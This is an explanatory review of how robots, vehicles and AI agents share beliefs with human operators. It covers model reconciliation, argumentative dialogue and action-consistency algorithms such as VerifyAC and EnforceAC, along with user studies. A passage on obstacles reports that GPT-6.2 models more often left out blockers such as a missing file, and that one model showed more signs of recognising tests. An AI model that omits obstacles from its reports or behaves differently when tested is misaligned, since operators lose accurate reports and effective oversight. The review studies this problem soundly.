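1. The robot proposes a four-step plan. The human replies with a one-step plan, which is to put b on a.
2. The robot objects that it must be holding b first. The human adds a step to pick it up.
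3. The robot objects that it can't pick up b while something is on top of it. The human now accepts the robot's plan.

The human's third error is about how to take one block off another. It doesn't affect the length of this plan, so the robot never discovers it. If the blocks were arranged differently, the same error would lead the human to suggest an impossible plan, and the robot would notice.

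In tests with programs playing both parts, agreement took between one and seven rounds. Dung and Son assume that both sides are truthful, use the same vocabulary and never lose a message. Real operators would also have to answer with complete plans or exact objections, which few would have time to do. On the example link, seven rounds would take 140 seconds if each message waited for the next ten-second slot, and the vehicle would have passed the last junction by then.

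In *Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), the person asks the questions, so the software needs no model of the person beforehand. The researchers tested 97 people on a story about a home robot that had lost its internet connection. One group received a single explanation, based on what the story had already told them. The other could choose up to four follow-up questions. The second group averaged 2.60 out of 4 on a comprehension test, compared with 0.30 for the first, and was more satisfied.

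That difference is suspiciously large. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, guessing would produce a score well above 0.30, so the single explanation may have steered people towards particular wrong answers. People who asked questions also received more information, so the experiment doesn't show that dialogue works better than a longer explanation. Within the second group, those who asked more than one question scored 3.02 and those who asked only one scored 1.18, but they chose how many questions to ask.

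*Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024) combines the two approaches by building up an estimate of the person's model as the conversation proceeds.

### Corrections in both directions

All these methods treat the robot's model as the correct one. *Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* (Moorman, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that either side starts with a correct model. In its framework, the robot predicts what the person will do, and the person has expectations about the robot. Either can start a conversation when the other does something unexpected. The person can interrupt, or the robot can describe what it expected the person to do and what they did instead, then ask about the difference.

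A language model infers from the person's words which fact is missing and whether the person or the robot lacks it. If the robot lacks it, another language model updates the robot's planning model, and the robot states the change. If the person lacks it, the robot supplies it. The person then repeats what the robot said to show that they have understood. The exchange is complete when each side can predict the other's behavior accurately enough, which can happen before they agree on every fact.

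Moorman and colleagues proposed a study with people but reported no results. Participants would prepare a dinner party with a robot, choosing a dish, cooking, setting the table and loading the dishwasher. The person, the robot, both or neither would lack some of the necessary facts. The researchers would count the facts on which the two models differed as the conversations went on, and would use SAGAT to find out what the person believed. However, both sides would start with correct but incomplete information, so even a successful study would not show whether such conversations remove false beliefs or spread them.

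Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, built a working two-way system for a robot arm on a wheelchair, designed for people with severe motor impairments. The user asks why the robot can't do something. A language model compares the question with the robot's records in a fixed order and stops at the first explanation that fits:

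1. The robot has no record of that kind of object. Example: a toy pineapple.
2. The robot can do what the user wants, so there is no mismatch.
3. The robot knows that kind of object but has not detected one nearby.
4. The action has an unmet requirement. Example: the robot has not registered that it is holding the bottle it should pour from.
5. Nobody has trained the robot to do it. Example: cutting an apple.

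The robot needs no complete model of the user, because the question itself reveals which expectation has failed.

The user can accept the explanation or contradict it. If the robot says a microwave is closed and the user answers that it is open, the software overwrites its record. If the user insists that an undetected cup is on the table, the language model looks for it in the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the user guides the arm to the cup and the software records it there. Missing skills and unknown kinds of object usually require an expert.

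Besch and colleagues tested the system on 40 recorded episodes, running each three times on a simulated copy of the robot:

| Task | Episodes | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining that the robot has not detected an object | 13 | 100% |
| Explaining an unmet requirement | 11 | 78.8% |
| The same, with a dictionary of unusual names | 11 | 92.4% |
| Suggesting how to recover | 16 | 78.1% |

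The dictionary helped because the robot's records listed a kitchen cabinet as "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes mistook for a bag. A model given the camera image but not the robot's records did considerably worse on all the tasks. One of the researchers and the language model that produced the answers each graded them. Their grades agreed closely, but neither grader was independent. In a pilot on the real robot, the experimenters gave the commands themselves, and they left a user study to future work. The figures therefore measure how often the explanations were correct, but not whether they would help the people who need the robot.

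Overwriting the robot's record with what the user says corrects the robot's mistakes but also copies the user's. A vehicle with a text link could instead treat a contradiction as evidence. Suppose it assigns a probability of 0.1 to a bridge being open, and the operator writes that the bridge is open. If such statements are wrong one time in twenty, the probability rises to 0.095 ÷ (0.095 + 0.045), or about 0.68. That is just enough to make the bridge the better route, but if the vehicle then detected a barrier, the probability would fall and it could choose another route.

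### Obstacles that agents leave out

Operators can contradict only what a machine reports. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the new models scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

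OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", but an omission misleads the operator whether or not the model has anything like an intention to deceive. Suppose two agents each meet an obstacle in one task out of ten. The first mentions 95 per cent of its obstacles and the second mentions 70 per cent. When a report mentions no obstacle, the chance that there was one is 0.6 per cent for the first agent and 3.2 per cent for the second. The two reports look identical, so an operator used to the first agent would check too little after switching to the second.

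The added instructions work like an agreement reached before the task. They lengthen later messages only when there is an obstacle to report. A stricter rule could require every report to include a line for obstacles, even if it only says "none". An agent that didn't mention a missing file would then be making a false statement, which software could check against the log.

Tang and colleagues found that coding agents sometimes break instructions, so instructions are not a complete solution. Agents may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary work. According to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was in a test.

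### When a question is worth asking

An agent that isn't sure what the operator wants can also use its next message to ask. Language models seem to do this less than people. Lindley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shaikh and colleagues in which models wrote the next turn in existing conversations. The models took fewer steps than people to establish mutual understanding, and appeared to assume common ground. Lindley and colleagues also cite work from 2025 and 2026 showing that models can fail to ask clarifying questions, or can clear up ambiguous wording while missing a deeper disagreement about the task. These studies show that the problem exists, but not how often it affects today's agents, which have changed a lot since 2024.

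A team can make questions part of its procedure. Lindley and colleagues observed scientists whose agent asked them structured questions, one at a time, before it wrote any code. Once, three team members gave three different answers to the same question. The scientists said they left these sessions with a clearer shared understanding. But much of their discussion while settling on an answer never reached the agent's records, so they ended up with a better picture than the agent did.

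A question is useful only if the answer could change what the agent does, so training a model simply to ask more questions would not be enough. The vehicle that has detected a closed barrier and then receives the order "take the bridge" gives a probability of 0.17 to the operator wanting an inspection and 0.83 to the operator wanting to arrive soon. Suppose missing the inspection is as bad as a 60-minute delay, and driving to the barrier for no reason wastes 10 minutes.

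| Vehicle's choice | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Take the detour | 0.17 × 60 ≈ 10 minutes |
| Drive to the barrier | 0.83 × 10 ≈ 8 minutes |
| Ask first | The time it takes to get an answer |

If an answer takes one minute, asking saves about seven minutes. If the probability of an inspection were only 0.01, taking the detour would have an expected loss of 0.6 minutes, and asking would take more time than it saved. A useful training target would therefore reward an agent for asking in the first case and for staying silent in the second. If training rewarded every question equally, the agent would ask too many, and operators would soon learn to ignore them.

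### Attention and false agreement

An explanation uses the operator's attention even when the link has bandwidth to spare. If each of the 43 vehicles that one Waymo agent looks after sent one explanation an hour, and each took 20 seconds to read, the agent would spend more than 14 minutes an hour reading them. Dialogue can take much longer. When Vasileiou and colleagues ran simulated dialogues between programs with very large sets of conflicting facts, some averaged more than 500 moves. The dialogues brought the two sets of facts closer together than a single explanation did, but no operator could take part in one that long while supervising a vehicle.

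Operators also forget. Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik (2022), in *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming*, point out that people can't absorb a long list when told it only once and may forget a detail within minutes. An agent that ignores these limits will assume the operator knows everything it has sent, which creates a new second-order error.

A more serious objection is that a good explanation can persuade an operator to accept a false belief. The equation for model reconciliation compares the operator's model with the robot's and has no term for the true state of the world. *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios* (2024) states that the agent assumes its own model is correct. If the autopilot on the Royal Majesty had used this method, it would have answered an officer's doubts with the position from the faulty receiver.

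Vasileiou and colleagues prove that every dialogue in their system ends in success, which they define as the person being able to derive the robot's decision from the robot's reasons. They intend people to be free to reject a decision they understand. But operators may confuse understanding a decision with accepting it, especially when they are busy and the explanation is fluent. Having operators repeat the explanation, as Moorman and colleagues suggest, tests only whether they understood it.

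The danger is greater than the machine's overall accuracy suggests, because explanations are most needed when the machine and the operator disagree. Suppose the machine is right about 90 per cent of yes-or-no questions and the operator about 80 per cent, with independent errors. In 100 questions, they would disagree on about 26, with the machine right on 18 and the operator right on 8. The machine is therefore wrong in almost a third of disagreements, and an operator who always accepted its explanations would adopt a false belief in those 8 cases.

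The machine can reduce this risk by sending its evidence instead of its conclusion. An operator who knows that a parade is crossing the road before the bridge can discount a report of "stationary traffic ahead", but couldn't tell that the parade was relevant if the machine reported only "bridge blocked".

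## Coordinating while beliefs still differ

An operator and a vehicle can sometimes act without first resolving a disagreement. Suppose the operator at the bridge has to send a mechanic to meet the vehicle. A joint action then combines the vehicle's route with the mechanic's. Two parties have action consistency if they choose the same joint action, even if their beliefs differ. The earlier beliefs of 0.70 and 0.95 meet this condition because both favor the bridge, so neither party needs to know the other's figure.

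Without action consistency, each party carries out its part of a different plan. A vehicle at 0.1 plans for itself and the mechanic to take the detour, while an operator at 0.8 plans for both to take the bridge. So the vehicle takes the detour and the mechanic drives to the bridge, which neither party wanted.

*Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks with Explicit Reasoning* (2022) describes earlier work in which a robot monitors how far its knowledge diverges from its estimate of what the person knows. A robot that sent a message whenever this gap was large would interrupt the parties at 0.70 and 0.95 for no benefit. A message is more useful when the two might choose different actions.

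### Three checks before staying silent

Kundu, Shimron and colleagues (2024), in *Action-Consistent Decentralized Belief Space Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs and Limited Data Sharing*, developed a method of this kind for two robots that have shared only some of their observations. Each robot has a model of the other's sensors, so it can list everything the other might have observed. An algorithm called VerifyAC then makes three checks:

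1. Which joint action does this robot prefer, given what it has observed?
2. Which would the other robot prefer, for each observation it may have made?
3. Which would the other robot expect this one to prefer, for each observation that this one may have made as far as the other can tell?

If every answer is the same joint action, the robots can act without a message.

Suppose the operator and the vehicle both left the depot estimating a 0.4 probability that the bridge was open. The operator has since looked at a map, which moved their estimate to either 0.5 or 0.3. The vehicle has detected stationary traffic, which lowered its estimate to 0.1, but a clear road would have raised it to 0.6. The bridge is the better route only if the probability that it is open is above 0.625.

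| Vehicle's check | Beliefs considered | Preferred route |
|---|---|---|
| Its own preference | 0.1 | Detour |
| What the operator may prefer | 0.5 or 0.3 | Detour in both cases |
| What the operator thinks the vehicle may prefer | 0.1 or 0.6 | Detour in both cases |

All three checks pass. If the operator's possible beliefs were 0.8 and 0.5 instead, the second check would fail. An operator at 0.8 would send the mechanic to the bridge and one at 0.5 would choose the detour, so the vehicle couldn't predict the choice.

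The third check is necessary because it detects when silence would leave the operator in doubt. Suppose the operator is again at 0.5 or 0.3, but a clear road would have put the vehicle at 0.7. The vehicle can still predict that the operator prefers the detour, but the operator can't rule out that the vehicle is at 0.7 and about to take the bridge. They would meet on the detour if both followed their own preference, but the operator doesn't know this and might keep the mechanic waiting for more news.

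### When the checks fail

A second algorithm, EnforceAC, decides who sends what. If a robot's third check fails, it sends one or more of its observations. If its second check fails, it doesn't need to request anything, because the other robot runs the same calculation as its third check and will send its data unprompted. The robots then repeat the checks and share more if necessary. Kundu and colleagues prove that this process always ends, at the latest when the robots have shared everything.

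If a clear road would have raised the vehicle's belief to 0.7, the vehicle could use a spare mode code to report the stationary traffic. If the map and the traffic are independent evidence, an operator's belief of 0.5 would fall to about 0.14, and a belief of 0.3 would fall to about 0.07. In either case, the operator would choose the detour and would now know that the vehicle prefers it too. The vehicle still wouldn't know what the map showed, so its belief would stay at 0.1.

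The procedure can also lead the parties to send more than necessary. Suppose the common starting figure was 0.65 and the map left the operator at 0.8 or 0.5. The second and third checks both fail, so both parties send their evidence. The vehicle's message alone would have been enough, because it would have lowered the operator's figure from 0.8 to about 0.19, or from 0.5 to about 0.06.

EnforceAC guarantees that both robots choose the same joint action, and that each would have chosen it based on the information it has. The guarantee requires the robots to have the same goals, know each other's models and past actions, and break ties by the same rule. Messages must also arrive instantly and without errors.

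Even then, the joint action may not be the best one given everything the two robots have observed together. Suppose both robots start at 0.5, and each sees independent evidence that moves it to 0.6 or 0.4. The detour is the better choice at either value, so all the checks pass and neither robot sends anything. But if both have moved to 0.6, their combined odds are 1.5 × 1.5, or 2.25 to 1, a probability of 0.69. The bridge would then take about 9 minutes on average, compared with 10 for the detour.

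Shimron and Indelman (2025), in *Towards Optimal Performance and Action Consistency Guarantees in Dec-POMDPs with Inconsistent Beliefs*, try to correct this. In their method, each robot works out the best joint action for every set of observations the two might have between them, and picks the action most likely to be best. It then calculates how likely the other robot is to pick the same one. A vehicle at 0.6 would find a 52 per cent chance that the operator was also at 0.6 and the bridge was better. That would fall below a reasonable threshold, so the vehicle would send a message.

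In 75 simulated searches for fires, judged on the robots' combined data, the new version scored −7.45 on average, a relaxed version of VerifyAC scored −7.55, and sharing everything scored −7.44. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of about 0.4. The new version and the relaxed VerifyAC communicated equally often, about an eighth as much as full sharing. With both methods, the robots still chose different joint actions in about a quarter of planning sessions.

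### What the relaxed checks save

In VerifyAC, a check fails if even one unlikely observation favors another action, so Kundu and colleagues also developed a relaxed version that weights each possible observation by its probability. A robot stays silent if its preferred action is the most probable choice in both the second and third checks, or if that action's probability exceeds a set threshold. This gives a probability, not a guarantee, that the robots' actions will match. A simplified form saves time by examining only some of the possible observations, adding more until one action is clearly ahead.

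They tested the algorithms in a simulated search for disaster victims. Two robots moved around a grid for 200 steps, and each could observe only the square it was on, with a 25 per cent chance of error. The table gives the range of averages for three kinds of starting belief, with the relaxed versions at their lowest threshold, 0.1.

| Method | Messages | Steps with different joint actions | Computing time |
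|---|---|---|---|
| Share everything | 400 | 0 | 1.2–1.4 seconds |
| Share nothing | 0 | 173–180 | 1.2–1.3 seconds |
| EnforceAC | 238–250 | 0 | 13–18 seconds |
| Relaxed version | 167–175 | 0–2 | 53–409 seconds |
| Relaxed and simplified | 167–182 | 0–2 | 30–147 seconds |

By these counts, EnforceAC saved about 40 per cent of the messages, although the paper gives a range of 40 to 60 per cent. The relaxed version saved more than half and rarely caused a mismatch.

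EnforceAC took longer to run because the number of possible histories grows exponentially while the robots share nothing. If a vehicle can make one of five observations in each ten-second cycle, there are 15,625 possible sequences after a minute. EnforceAC still needed less than a tenth of a second per step on a laptop processor. That would be fast enough for the example link, though a real street has far more possible observations than a grid.

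The method is less reliable when messages can't get through. With communication blocked at 30 of the 200 steps, robots using EnforceAC chose different joint actions at about 16 steps, compared with about 21 for robots that tried to share everything. On a real link, the receiver could also mistake a lost message for a sign that all the checks had passed.

The results were much weaker on data recorded by real robots, which used cameras to map an indoor space. Over 30 runs, robots that shared nothing chose different joint actions in 38 per cent of planning sessions. With a threshold of 0.8, the relaxed version reduced this only to 24 per cent, although the robots shared 82 per cent as many visual observations as with full sharing. With a threshold of 0.1, they differed in 31 per cent of sessions and shared 76 per cent as many observations as with full sharing.

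Estimation errors could explain the 24 per cent, which the relaxed rule itself can't account for. Two different actions can't both have a probability above 0.8, so if both robots calculated the probabilities exactly, at least one would send a message whenever they disagreed. In the grid simulation, a threshold of 0.7 produced no mismatches. On the camera data, the software had to estimate the probabilities from samples, only ten in the paper's illustrated example, so the two robots could reach different estimates and each wrongly conclude that they agreed. For a machine with cameras, the quality of these estimates may matter more than the choice of threshold.

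### Replacing one robot with a person

A human operator doesn't fully meet any of the main conditions. The operator may have a goal the vehicle's software doesn't include, such as inspecting the bridge. They may have heard about the bridge in a phone call, which the software doesn't list as a possible observation. They won't work through every observation the vehicle might have made, so they may not realise when the vehicle expects them to send something.

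The vehicle can make the first two checks by itself if it has a model of the operator. The third is harder because it depends on what the operator thinks the vehicle can detect. An operator who believes the vehicle can't recognise a queue of traffic won't consider that it may have found one. Training can reduce this problem by teaching operators what the sensors detect and which routes the software then prefers.

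People also don't always choose the option they believe is best. Suppose an operator's belief is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.3, both of which favor the detour. Under the earlier model of noisy choice, this operator would choose the detour only about 91 per cent of the time, so a check that would be conclusive for a robot would be wrong about 9 per cent of the time for this person.

A probabilistic check can take this into account. If sending the mechanic to the wrong road wastes 30 minutes, a 9 per cent chance of a mismatch gives an expected loss of nearly three minutes. A message that takes the operator ten seconds to read is then worth sending, even though both of the operator's possible beliefs favor the detour. If the mistake would waste only one minute, the expected loss would be about five seconds, and the vehicle should not send the message. This calculation gives the threshold a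 practical basis, but it needs a good estimate of how often operators make unexpected choices.

A machine may have to estimate separately how willing each operator is to adapt. The robot in *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) makes this estimate for its partner and updates it as they work. A vehicle could learn which operators usually accept its route and which usually insist on their own, and choose its messages accordingly.

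### Safe actions and default rules

Sometimes one party can choose an action that works reasonably well whatever the other believes or does. The operator could have the mechanic wait at the last junction, from which it takes 8 minutes to reach the vehicle on either road. If going straight to the right road causes no delay and going to the wrong one causes a 30-minute delay, waiting gives the shortest expected delay whenever the operator gives each road at least a 27 per cent chance. The operator can decide this without a message or a detailed model of the vehicle.

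The detour takes 10 minutes whether the bridge is open or blocked. If the operator and the vehicle can't settle their disagreement, the detour is also the better compromise, because the operator expects to lose less time by accepting it than the vehicle expects to lose by accepting the bridge.

The driverless car in Austin could have stayed stopped for the school bus's signals, whichever of the two was right about them, and the only consequence would have been a short wait. Some situations have no such option. During San Francisco's power cut, stationary vehicles got in the way of emergency services, and an airliner about to land cannot stop. Designers should therefore identify the safe options for each stage of a task instead of treating one action as safe everywhere.

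The parties can also agree on a default beforehand, as with lost-link rules. The simplest default is a fixed joint action, such as always taking the detour. Kundu and colleagues point out that this ensures consistency but can be arbitrarily far from the best choice. If the bridge is open on 95 per cent of trips, for example, crossing it takes 4.8 minutes on average, so always taking the detour adds more than five minutes per trip.

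A rule about who decides is less wasteful because the choice then reflects at least one party's information. At the bridge, it would make sense for the vehicle to choose the route, since its view of the traffic is more recent than the morning's map. The operator still has to find out which route the vehicle chose before sending the mechanic, either from a mode code or from the vehicle's position after the junction. The rule should also allow exceptions, because the operator sometimes knows something the vehicle doesn't.

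### Experiments with machines that choose when to speak

*Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) reports a test in which a robot worked beside a person in a mock kitchen. The person made sandwiches while the robot poured juice, and they couldn't use the same station at the same time. Planning software called CommPlan decided every 0.3 seconds whether the robot should move or speak. The robot could announce its next action, ask where the person was going, or tell them where to make the next sandwich.

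CommPlan weighs the benefit of each message against a penalty that is higher soon after the previous message. For the first three seconds, the penalty is 15^(1 − t/3) points, where t is the number of seconds since the last message, so it falls from 15 points to 1. It then stays at 1. The software learned how people move around the kitchen from recordings of three people, but the researchers set people's likely reactions to messages by hand, assuming, for instance, that people would answer 90 per cent of questions.

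Fifteen participants worked with a robot that used CommPlan, a silent robot, and a robot that followed a hand-written rule for when to speak. The score deducted points for time and collisions.

| Robot | Average score | Average time | Messages from robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −292 | 95 seconds | 0 |
| Hand-written rule | −312 | 99 seconds | 4.4 |
| CommPlan | −236 | 88 seconds | 5.4 |

CommPlan scored significantly better than both other robots, but the differences in time and in participants' opinions of the robots were not significant. CommPlan spoke slightly more than the robot using the hand-written rule, so its better score did not come from speaking less. The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from better-timed messages and how much from better movement, because CommPlan planned speech and movement together, while the other robots planned their movements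 without considering speech.

In the study by Unhelkar and colleagues, the person and the robot could both see the whole kitchen, and only their intentions were hidden. The results are evidence that a machine can choose useful messages about intent, but the researchers did not test what happens when the person and the machine hold different beliefs about the world.

Pairs scored lower when both partners could send messages than when neither could in an experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), reported in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*. Each of the 68 participants prepared burgers in a fast-paced video game with an agent driven by a language model, which decided for itself whether to send a message. In some pairs both partners could send messages, in others only the person or only the agent could, and in the rest neither could. Pairs with no messages had the highest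 average best scores, at 177 and 181 with two versions of the agent. Pairs in which both could send messages had the lowest, at 164 and 165.

Most participants who could send messages averaged fewer than one per game, and most of all participants thought that messages added to their burden. Participants steered with the keyboard and had to click buttons with a mouse to send a message, whereas the kitchen robot spoke aloud to people whose eyes and hands were busy. Participants relied more on the agent's actions than on its messages to understand it. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A current model might write more useful messages, but people would still have to stop and read them.

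One version of the agent inferred the human player's habits and adapted its behavior to them. When the researchers paired the agents with a fixed computer program, this ability raised the average score from 115.5 to 136. With people, it made no significant difference to the score, although participants felt that the agent understood them better. Methods that improve coordination between two programs, such as EnforceAC, may likewise do little for a program and a person, so they need to be tested with people.
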